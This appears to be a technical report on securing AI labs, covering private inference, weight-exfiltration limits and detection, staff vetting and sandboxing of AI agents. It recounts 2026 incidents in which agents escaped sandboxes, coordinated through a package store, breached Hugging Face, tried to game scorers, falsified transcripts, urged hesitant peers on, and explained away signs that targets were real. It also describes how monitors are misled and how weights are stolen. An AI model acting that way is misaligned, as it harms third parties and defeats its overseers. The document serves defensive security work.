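Whenever a company serves its model on someone else's machines, the customer, the model owner and the operator depend on each other. This creates the three-way "Trust Dilemma" that Guo and Tomlinson describe.

Private inference covers several designs that reduce this dependence:

| Design | Customer | Model owner | Operator |
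|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and ordinary access rules | Relies on promises not to read or keep its text | Relies on the operator's staff | Can inspect the programs it runs |
| Confidential computing | Sends text only to hardware and software that it can verify | Releases weights only to approved machines | Can prove that its staff can't read the data, but can't easily inspect what runs |
| A copy of the model on the customer's own machines | Keeps its text in-house | Has to protect weights in someone else's building | Is the customer itself |
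| Calculating on encrypted prompts | Reveals its text to nobody | Keeps the weights, but can't read prompts to detect abuse | Sees only encrypted text |

Computing on encrypted prompts gives the customer the strongest privacy but is still far too slow for everyday use of large models. Confidential computing is the most practical choice for a service that must be both fast and private. The customer's software checks the server's attestation, then encrypts the prompt so that it can be decrypted only inside the server's protected memory.

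With attestation, a customer can verify which software is running, but not what that software does with the prompt. If the owner publishes the serving code, anyone can check whether it keeps or forwards text. An owner that wants to keep the code secret can have an outside auditor examine it, but the customer then has to trust the auditor.

Anthropic's September report alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days while its customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Some requests contained internal code and working passwords. Attestation could let customers check which model is loaded and confirm that the software cannot send their text elsewhere.

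Confidential computing doesn't remove every risk. TEE.fail showed that someone who can open a server may be able to forge its attestation. Packet sizes and shared caches can still leak information, so a private service also needs defences against those leaks.

The harder conflict is with abuse detection, because a model owner that can't read prompts can't easily see that hundreds of accounts are sending variations of the same one. The owner can run a detector inside the protected memory that outputs only a warning, and it can still examine network addresses, payments and token counts. But investigators can't read the prompts that triggered a warning, which makes it harder to clear an innocent customer or discover a new kind of attack. The owner could limit its most private service to customers whose identity it has verified. Many hospitals and law firms would probably give up anonymity to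 keep their text private.

### What the engineer must know

This work requires an engineer who has run busy internet services and understands authentication, API design and network encryption. The engineer also needs to know how inference servers combine requests and reuse caches, because many ordinary security reviewers would treat a fast cache as a performance feature without examining it further. The job also includes reading open-source Python code, as ShadowMQ showed, and measuring small timing differences without mistaking network noise for a leak.

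Detecting distillation takes different skills. The engineer must be able to search billions of records for linked accounts, estimate how many innocent customers a rule would catch, and work with lawyers on what the company may keep or share. Few people will be expert in both server software and fraud analysis, so a developer will usually need at least two specialists. They should investigate cases together, because one may close the case of a stolen key as routine theft when the key belongs to a network the other is tracking.

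## Keeping model weights and research secrets inside

Distillation gives a rival only an imitation of a model, so a thief may try to steal the weights or the research behind them instead. The two need different protection. A limit on outgoing data can stop the weights from leaving because they are so large, but it won't stop a research idea, which takes little data to describe.

A developer can protect model weights by, in order, reducing the number of copies and of people who can reach them, requiring a second person's approval for access, allowing only approved software near the weights, isolating them in an enclave, and capping the data that can leave. The order matters because the later controls protect only the copies the developer knows about, so a cap on the enclave's outbound data doesn't protect a forgotten checkpoint in a research folder.

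### Fewer copies and fewer people

Every copy of the weights should have an entry in a register that lists its location, purpose, deletion date and the person responsible for it. Registers go out of date, so the security team should regularly compare this one with the contents of the storage systems. The key service's records also help, because they show which encrypted copies people open.

The people who could obtain the model weights are hard to count. Some have permission to read the files, and others could give themselves permission, such as the storage system's administrators, the engineers who maintain the login software and the staff who run the key service. A manager can check whether anyone could currently obtain the weights without another person's help, and nobody should be able to.

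A guarded interface lets most researchers work without a copy of the weights, but it will not support every experiment. If adding a function to the interface takes a month, researchers will ask for exceptions, and each exception usually creates another copy.

### A second person's approval

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's two-party authorization for access to model weights. An employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. An attacker who takes over one account can't reach the weights with that account alone. The permission expires automatically, so the security team has fewer open sessions to watch.

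The usual weakness of two-person approval is an approver who always says yes. Approvers need to see which file the person wants, on which machine, for what operation and for how long, and the system should grant only that. If a request to fix one training job opens the whole weight store for eight hours, the approver has granted far more access than the request described. Warning signs include approvals within seconds, pairs of colleagues who approve only each other, and months without a refusal. The security team can also submit a few requests with poor reasons and count how many are approved.

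The rule has to cover the approval system itself, because an administrator who can switch that system off can act without anyone's approval. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic key between two people, so that neither half works alone. Their SL5 draft requires at least one of the two to be a custodian from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They also repeat NIST's advice to rotate the duty, which makes it harder for two people to conspire. The main difficulty is keeping enough approvers on call, including at night, when staff may need a checkpoint to restart a failed training run.

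### Approved software and the enclave

Malicious software on an approved person's machine can use that person's access. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on its employees' devices and expects this to stop less sophisticated malware. For the code repositories that hold weights and security systems, it requires a cryptographic signature on every change and extra reviews of some changes. It uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes. This saves time, but attackers can write code to mislead a model that reviews it, so a person should approve any change that affects access to weights.

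An approved list is impractical across a whole research cluster, but it can work in a weight enclave, which holds only the systems for training, inference, fine-tuning and studying the model's internals. All other systems stay outside and send requests through a narrow interface.

The boundary works best when little data has to cross it. Thiergart and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the traffic:

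- Put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave.
- Delete the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer.
- Send totals instead of raw results.
- Send out only a plan for an experiment, and let a less capable model outside carry it out.

Moving more systems inside gives an attacker more software to exploit there. Deleting the reasoning reduces the amount of data but may remove what a researcher needed to understand a result. The developer has to make these choices separately for each kind of work.

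### What Anthropic deployed in May 2025

Anthropic introduced these measures in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, as part of a set of more than 100 security controls. It described most of them as established good practice, but called its limit on outbound data preliminary and experimental. It hoped eventually to set the limit so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of its network could not easily steal the weights before being detected. It also said it might one day have to keep weights on a network with no outside connection.

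Anthropic's account includes no figure for the limit and no test of how well it worked. The company says an early benefit was that engineers had to find out how data left their systems before they could restrict it. It listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its controls as a next step, which matters because a thief needs only one connection that the limit doesn't cover. The protections also did not cover attacks by states that target the company or by insiders with access to the systems that process weights.

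Keri Warr of Anthropic has since co-written three studies of how to restrict or check outbound data, which suggests that the company is still developing this control. The industry as a whole is further behind. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group behind the SL5 draft, expects AI to begin automating AI research before leading developers reach SL5.

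### How long a theft takes

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a system, which makes large model weights slow to steal. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief with an ordinary data-centre connection of 100 gigabits a second could copy it out in 80 seconds. With a limit of one megabyte a second, the copy would take 11.6 days, and at 100 kilobytes a second it would take 116 days.

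A public service can't freely choose such a low rate, because it has to send answers. Sending a million tokens a second, at four bytes each, takes 4 MB a second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could copy the model out in 2.9 days.

Thieves can also compress the weights much further than companies do, because they don't need the model to stay fast to run, and then repair the damage with extra training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 per cent of its original training data. Its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by only 1.6 per cent. A model with random weights learned nothing useful from the same training, so the compressed copy had kept most of the original's knowledge.

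The team describes this as 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 is about 14-fold. The one-trillion-weight model would compress less because it already uses eight bits per weight. At 1.15 bits, it would shrink to about 144 gigabytes (GB), a seventh of its original size.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might compress to 0.1 bits per weight. They base this on how closely the compressed weights match the originals, and they didn't test whether the compressed model still works, so the last column of this table describes a possible risk more than a likely outcome.

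| Outbound rate | 1 TB, uncompressed | 144 GB, at 1.15 bits per weight | 12.5 GB, at 0.1 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds | 12 seconds | 1 second |
| 4 MB a second | 2.9 days | 10 hours | 52 minutes |
| 1 MB a second | 11.6 days | 40 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 100 kB a second | 116 days | 17 days | 35 hours |

A developer should therefore base its cap on the size of a compressed model and apply it at the boundary that all the machines share. If 1,000 servers each had their own limit of 1 MB a second, together they could send out the full terabyte in 17 minutes.

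### Choosing a limit

How much the cap must slow a theft depends on how quickly the developer can react. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes thefts that finish before anyone can intervene, thefts that take days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the model may be obsolete before the thief has all of it. A cap can make a theft of the first kind take days or weeks, but someone still has to notice it in time.

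Making the theft slow enough to be worthless is much harder. To make copying the 144 GB take a year, the developer would have to limit the service's output to about 4.6 kB a second, or roughly 1,100 tokens, while the service in the example sends a million tokens a second. An isolated research enclave might manage at that rate, but a popular public service can't, so it needs other ways to detect theft.

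The table assumes that the thief collects everything the service sends. In practice, an intruder who hides weights in answers also needs accounts to receive them. Brown and colleagues estimate the time with a simple formula:

days = compressed size ÷ (data per account per day × number of accounts × share of the data that can hide weights)

Suppose a thief has 10,000 accounts that each receive 1 MB of text a day, and can hide weights in a tenth of that text. The thief can then extract 1 GB a day, so stealing the uncompressed model would take 1,000 days and stealing the 144 GB copy would take 144. If the developer has a 1 per cent chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing is about 1 in 23,000 without compression and 24 per cent with it. This calculation simplifies by keeping the daily chance constant, whereas a good investigator learns more as the theft continues.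 It still shows that compression greatly helps the thief by leaving the developer less time to detect the theft.

Defenders can use compression too, because a model's answers compress far better than its weights. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rewrite its answers more concisely, then encoded them using another model's predictions of each next word. This reduced the answers to about 3 per cent of their original size. At that ratio, the service in the example would need only 120 kB a second, and sending out the 144 GB copy would take two weeks instead of ten hours. The developer would have to run a second model outside the enclave to decode the answers, and customers would get the shortened version.

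The paper's title refers to a more extreme method, in which a small model improves its own answer by asking a large one ten yes-or-no questions. On school mathematics problems that the small model had first got wrong, it corrected 23 per cent with the large model's help and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions, so much of the improvement came from the extra thinking. The method isn't yet a substitute for sending the large model's answer.

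### Looking for weights hidden in answers

An intruder who controls an inference server can hide data in sentences that read normally. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server uses random numbers to pick one. When two tokens are about equally likely, the intruder can choose between them to send a 0 or a 1. A person or a filter for strange text is unlikely to notice.

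The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed should lead to the same choices. Rinberg and colleagues use this to check the server's work:

1. The gateway records each prompt, answer and seed in a log that nobody can alter.
2. A separate server picks some of the answers at random, in a way the intruder can't predict.
3. It runs a trusted copy of the model with the same seed and works out which token should have appeared at each position.
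4. The security team investigates if the differences are larger than normal.

Step 3 takes relatively little computation because the checking server already has the whole answer and can process all its tokens at once. But even uncompromised servers sometimes produce different answers, because small rounding differences between runs can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen. The team measured how much data an intruder could hide within these normal differences. For one model with 30 billion weights, it was less than 0.5 per cent of the outgoing information. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

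Compression reduces this margin as well. The 144 GB copy would take about 29 days at the same rate, if the thief could collect every answer. The method also assumes that nobody has compromised the checking server or the log, and that the intruder has no other way to send data out, such as varying the timing of the answers. The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so it belongs inside an enclave too.

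False alarms are a serious problem. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1 per cent in its abstract but 0.01 per cent in its list of results. If the rate applies to each token, a service that checked a million tokens a second would get between 100 and 10,000 false alarms a second. The 2025 work left the operator to decide how many alarms justify an investigation.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 rule classes as dangerous. In simulated sequences of 250 answers, this method flagged nearly all the honest traffic. It also missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, because such intruders pick likely tokens and the method flags unlikely ones.

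Their own method adds up evidence across answers. They first measure how often discrepancies of each size occur in honest answers, then keep a running score that rises when discrepancies occur more often than they did in those measurements. The method limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent, however long it runs. In the test, it caught every intruder who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. The limit holds only while the prompts, model and serving software resemble those in the original measurements, so the operator has to repeat them after an update.

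An intruder who knows the seed can do better by changing only the choices that rounding might have changed anyway. On one of the four models, the method never detected this intruder within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a service sending a million tokens a second would leak about 3.8 kB a second, and the 144 GB copy would take 14 months. A 32-byte encryption key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers. The check therefore helps against the theft of weights but gives little protection to small secrets.

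If a theft succeeds, a forensic watermark may help prove it. This is a hidden pattern in the weights that the developer can look for in a suspect model. Brown and colleagues found that it required few resources and was reasonably hard to remove. If each site's copy carried a different pattern, the developer could also learn which site the weights leaked from.

### Training across several sites

A company that can't get enough power or land in one place may want to train one model in several buildings. Thiergart and colleagues' requirements make this very difficult. Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Transfers that exceed the cap must travel on encrypted disks or other physical media.

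The conflict comes from the gradients that accelerators exchange after each batch of text. For a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full set of gradients is 2 TB. A link capped at 1 MB a second would take 23 days to send it, but training normally needs a new set every few seconds. A courier could carry 2 TB on one disk, but at one delivery a day, the more than 600,000 rounds of training that Olmo 3 needed would take over 1,600 years.

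The sites would therefore have to train separately for long periods and combine their results occasionally. The SL5 draft gives one speculative example, in which several sites do reinforcement learning and exchange gradients once a day on physical media. This might suit reinforcement learning because each site can work alone for much of the time while the model attempts problems. The draft doesn't show that the resulting model would be as good.

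The alternative is to allow a fast encrypted link between enclaves. The risk is that someone reads the weights in transit, since moving them from one enclave to another isn't itself a leak. For the less sensitive parts of its network, the draft permits links between sites if the traffic passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. The draft leaves open whether even this would stop a state. The devices should also block traffic when they fail, so one fault could halt a training run at every site.

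A developer that expects to need SL5 should settle this question before choosing its sites. If it plans for one large building, it may have to wait for enough power. If it plans for several and the rule stands, it may have to redesign its training method or accept a lower level of protection.

### Research secrets

Limits on outbound data do not protect research ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some of the most valuable insights in AI are among the easiest to pass on. The attention mechanism, the core of nearly all current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

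One study lists 44 ways research insights can leak. The experts consulted rated recruiting or deceiving staff, and exploiting careless procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Because these ratings come from only 20 experts' yes-or-no answers about each attack, they are better evidence that the human routes matter than of how much each one matters. Employees can also give secrets away by accident, in a conference talk or a conversation with friends.

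The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. A new training recipe might combine a way of choosing data, a change to the architecture and a schedule for the training run. The people who clean the data need only the first part. Each team can have its own documents, chat channels and code, with only a few named people allowed to see the whole recipe. Attackers then have to reach several people or systems to learn it.

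Because these divisions slow research, the laboratory has to choose which ideas to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer several questions that help:

- How long would it take to explain the idea, or to copy the code?
- How many people need it for their work?
- Can outsiders work it out from the product?
- Would it improve other models too?
- How soon will someone else discover it?

Protecting a research method may justify separating two teams if the method will stay useful for years and only a few people need to know it, but not if rivals will probably find it within six weeks. If the secret is a large body of code, ordinary controls on copying files still help.

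The value of secrecy is also uncertain. The report cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that good methods can partly make up for fewer chips, since its models matched leading American ones on several tests at a much lower reported cost. But the company's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek also used published methods and its own research, and secrecy at another laboratory would not have prevented it from using either.

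A laboratory that stops publishing gives up the benefits of open research. For example, the team behind the 2025 method for checking answers published its work and code. Within a year, a second team, which shared one member with the first, had found the problem with the method's alarms and proposed a better method. If the first team had kept its method secret, a company might have relied on it for longer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights laboratories should share, and suggest weighing the possible harm of each one.

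### Vetting staff

Controls on files can't stop a trusted researcher from describing an idea to an outsider, so laboratories also have to consider whom they trust. The SL5 draft gives every job a sensitivity level from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to the protected models and critical systems.

| Level | What the person accepts | How the company checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A confidentiality agreement and monitoring | A background questionnaire, periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
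| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | The questionnaire and closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also giving notice of travel and following two-party authorization | Also interviews with the person and their referees |
| SenL-5, for those who look after the weights | Also special handling rules and restrictions after leaving | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems |

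The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The difference is small, so most of the extra protection at the top has to come from the interviews and the monitoring. The monitoring should involve managers and the personnel department as well as the security team. According to NIST's catalogue, which the draft quotes, some insiders show warning signs at work before they act, such as persistent resentment or conflicts with colleagues. But many unhappy employees never steal anything, and a company that treats complaints as evidence of disloyalty may stop hearing about its own mistakes.

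The questionnaire, which Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86", is modeled on the form for US government security clearance applicants. A company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. It can't search intelligence files to find out whether a foreign agency has approached an applicant, which is one of the things it most needs to know. The draft therefore leaves open whether private vetting can ever be enough for SL5.

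The law also limits private checks. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that a California employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must say what the investigation will cover, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. A specialist in economic espionage told a US Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because the company would have to reveal its suspicions to the person being checked.

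In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told US defence and intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with AI companies, which may include help with vetting. The government could then tell a company whether it recommends giving someone access without sharing the intelligence behind the recommendation. This would fill a gap, but an applicant rejected because of a false report or mistaken identity might never learn why. Any such system should let rejected applicants appeal to someone who can see the evidence.

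Vetting also affects whom laboratories can hire. According to Just Security, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A rule against foreign staff would exclude many of the people who build the models, and some would go to competitors in other countries.

A dispute in June 2026 showed how disruptive such a rule could be. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation.

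Just Security argues for basing employee checks on access instead of nationality. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about travel, money and contacts abroad. The few who can move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face the most thorough investigation. Defence contractors already use similar plans. Some jobs would still need a government licence, and Chinese citizens would be barred from certain weapons-related work.

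This approach works only if the last group stays small, so it depends on the first control. If 500 people can copy the weights, the developer has to investigate all of them and monitor them closely for as long as they work there. If a guarded interface reduces that number to 20, the other 480 can keep more of their privacy and start work sooner.

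## Isolating AI agents that run on company systems

Interviews and background checks apply only to people, but AI agents now work on a company's systems too. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a training program, and the agent will edit files, install packages and run commands for hours, using keys the company gave it. Because it starts with legitimate access, as an employee does, it counts as an insider.

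An agent with no malicious motive or foreign backer can still cause harm by pursuing its task in ways nobody intended. A company may also run thousands of copies of one model at once, and these tend to make the same mistakes. In training and in tests of a model's abilities, each attempt at a task usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds the tools for that task, but several sandboxes failed in 2026.

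### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In each of the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym test, a model must use a given flaw to break into a program and retrieve hidden data called the flag. OpenAI ran the test without its product safeguards because they would have blocked the hacking it wanted to measure. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal package store that fetched software from the internet for many sandboxes. Many agents used the same credential to access the store.

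OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026, traces the trouble to May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for each other in the store. By 26 May some had exploited a flaw in it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed, but the leaders who handled later alerts didn't know about the notes. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the store. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July.

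The agents regained internet access the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, using previously unknown flaws and credentials that its users had left exposed online. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents also attacked OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster. An alert that day started the investigation that linked them to the break-in Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

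METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

Both accounts connect the attack to tasks that may have no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed. OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as searching for solutions on Hugging Face, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had their flags but believed the scorer would reject any obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

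METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. The team did not check OpenAI's account of its own investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the technical report that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI shut down the model most responsible, and Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that it had also halted some training.

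### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations in a total of six test runs out of 141,006. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, had left an internet connection open, although the models had been told there was none.

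The first search missed some runs. When Anthropic examined those, it found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised a real company, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
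| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

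In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. The January case went undetected for about seven months. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after each evaluation. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

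In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intend. It later withdrew that judgement because the models had tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in its transcript with clearer signs that the target was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Closing the open connection is therefore not enough, because a model that explains away warnings can also do damage inside a closed network.

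These were not the only cases. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Closing indirect routes to the internet

Sandboxes should have no outbound connection by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic unless someone allows it.

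Indirect routes are harder to find. OpenAI's sandboxes had no internet connection, but they could reach a package store that did. Engineers should list every service that a sandbox can reach, then everything those services can reach, and close any path that leads outside. Firewalls should enforce these limits from outside the sandbox, where neither an agent nor a hijacked service can change the rules. The package store can be an internal mirror that has no outside connection and gets its updates from a separate machine.

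As with any mirror, a missing package delays the work. Saved web pages are good enough for many experiments and make results easier to repeat, but they can't show how a model behaves on the live internet. OpenAI allows live page fetches for some lower-risk work, case by case. Live access is much riskier in hacking tests. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in one of its tests, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

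### Separate identities and no production keys

Each agent should have its own identity that expires when the task ends, like the short-lived certificates for training jobs. Nobody can tell from a shared credential which agent did what, and revoking it stops everybody's work. Separate identities add little load, since 20,000 agents each renewing a certificate every half hour would send the identity service about 11 requests a second. Adapting older services that accept only a shared password takes more effort. The services must also keep each agent's files separate, which METR says the package store was not designed to do.

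Test environments should contain no credentials that work on production systems. If an agent needs an outside service, such as a model's API, a relay outside the sandbox can add the credential to each approved request, so the agent never sees it. Engineers also have to clean up the environment between runs. In July, agents in one OpenAI evaluation used key material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access.

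Isolating an agent makes tests less realistic. To measure how well an agent manages cloud servers, engineers may have to build an imitation cloud, which can take weeks and may still behave differently from the real one. They can put fake credentials in the imitation cloud as tripwires. No legitimate task needs these credentials, so any attempt to use one should raise an alarm.

### Virtual machines instead of containers

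OpenAI's agents used a published kernel flaw to escape from a container. The company now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code that its models write or run. It restricts their network access at both the sandbox and the cluster, so one failure shouldn't open a route out.

Virtual machines use more memory and usually start more slowly. If each takes two seconds longer to start, a million sandboxes need an extra 23 days of machine time, which takes about half an hour when spread across 1,000 machines. That delay is acceptable for tasks that last hours, but more of a burden in training runs with many short tasks. Anthropic tests its own virtual machines for flaws by having unreleased models look for ways out.

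### Logs and live monitoring

The ExploitGym agents studied how to alter their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found small falsehoods in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Software outside the sandbox should still record network connections and system activity, and store the records where agents can't write, so that investigators can compare them with the transcript. Recording everything uses storage and slows the machines slightly, so operators may keep full records only for high-risk work.

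People can't read all this. Anthropic's wide search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a second look, and a person spending one minute on each would need more than 17 years without a break. Other models do most of the reading. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. At that rate, monitoring agents that run on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $9,800 a day.

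OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. It made this claim with hindsight, after studying the attack. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which block attempts to probe or leave a sandbox, caught this behaviour reliably in tests.

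### Stopping every agent

OpenAI began stopping its ExploitGym runs soon after the alert on 19 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they found another copy still in use. An operator needs a current list of running models, tasks and sandboxes so that it knows which agents to stop. The stop command should also revoke identities and cut network access, because an agent may have started programs elsewhere. The team should rehearse the shutdown on real workloads and measure how long it takes.

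Staff also need a rule for when to pause an activity. OpenAI now expects its staff to do so if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If one false alarm a day stopped a cluster for an hour, the developer would lose about 4 per cent of the cluster's capacity. Longer stoppages are much more disruptive. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that work was still waiting for manual review at the end of August.

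### Checking outside evaluators

None of these controls helps if a developer sends its model to a contractor with an open network. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to:

- confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed;
- have the model try to escape beforehand, without internet access and under close supervision;
- check that every task has a solution;
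- tell the model what it may and may not do;
- monitor each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Anthropic recommends instructing the model "You should not access the internet" rather than telling it that it has no access. The claim of no access can be wrong, as it was in all four incidents, and may then lead the model to treat real systems as simulated ones.

Checking for solutions probably takes the most work of these steps. If OpenAI instead dropped the 198 unsolved tasks, it would lose 22 per cent of ExploitGym, including some tasks that a better model might solve. An easier precaution is to give agents a working way to abandon a task, which might have prevented the January incident.

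Contractors need staff time for all this, and small ones may not have it. Anthropic also suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models while it prepared the new rules, which delayed evidence it needs to decide how to release the models. A developer shouldn't rely on a contractor's assurance alone. It can ask the contractor to run a program inside the sandbox that tries to contact an address the developer controls, then check whether anything arrives.

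### Whether defences against spies are enough

Thiergart and colleagues say that the defences against misaligned models "substantially overlap" with those against states. Their SL5 draft leaves measures specific to misaligned models for later.

The incidents partly support them. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that ordinary principles, such as limited permissions and separated networks, remain vital. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. The disconnected network in the SL5 draft would also have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to reach Hugging Face.

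It wouldn't have kept the agents from talking to each other or attacking the research cluster. Those risks remain in the confined areas where the draft lets AI models run experiments. Some defences against spies also work poorly for AI models. Vetting a model, for example, can't include interviews with former colleagues. Two-party authorisation works because two people seldom share a motive, so it may fail when both parties are copies of one model with the same flaw. When one of OpenAI's agents hesitated over an unauthorised step, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A person should therefore give the second approval for anything sensitive.

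Developers can also read a model's reasoning, replay its decisions and retrain it, which they can't do with employees. OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100 times rarer. But models do not yet behave dependably. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30 per cent of the time.

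Thiergart and colleagues are probably right about containment. But laboratories shouldn't wait for the next version before they monitor agents' actions and fix impossible tasks, since unmonitored actions and impossible tasks both contributed to the incidents of 2026. Laboratories also can't rely on existing tests to find every problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed in a model built for long tasks. OpenAI found them during limited internal use and paused access.

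### Skills for containing agents

Engineers who isolate agents need to know virtual machines, firewalls and identity systems thoroughly. They also need to understand how tasks and scorers shape a model's behaviour, because a broken task can lead a model to look for a way out of its isolated environment during an otherwise harmless test. They should be able to read a long transcript sceptically and check it against network records.

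They also need the authority to stop a colleague's experiment, and the judgement to use it. In June, OpenAI's staff correctly linked the alarm to an evaluation but let the evaluation continue. A manager can test how staff would respond by running a harmless agent that tries a tripwire credential in the middle of the night and timing how long they take to stop every copy of it.

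## Testing, incident response and outside audit

A night-time drill with a tripwire credential tests only one alarm and the people who answer it. To find out whether a thief could get past all of its defences in turn, a developer can pay people to try. Security engineers call this red teaming.

### Stealing a dummy checkpoint

The exercise needs a goal that the attackers clearly either reach or miss. A good one is to move a dummy checkpoint from the weight enclave to a machine outside the company without anyone noticing. The dummy is a file of random numbers with the same format, encryption and permissions as a real checkpoint, and its own entry in the register of copies. A thief might shrink a real one-terabyte model to about 144 gigabytes, but random numbers don't compress, so the developer should repeat the exercise with a dummy of that smaller size.

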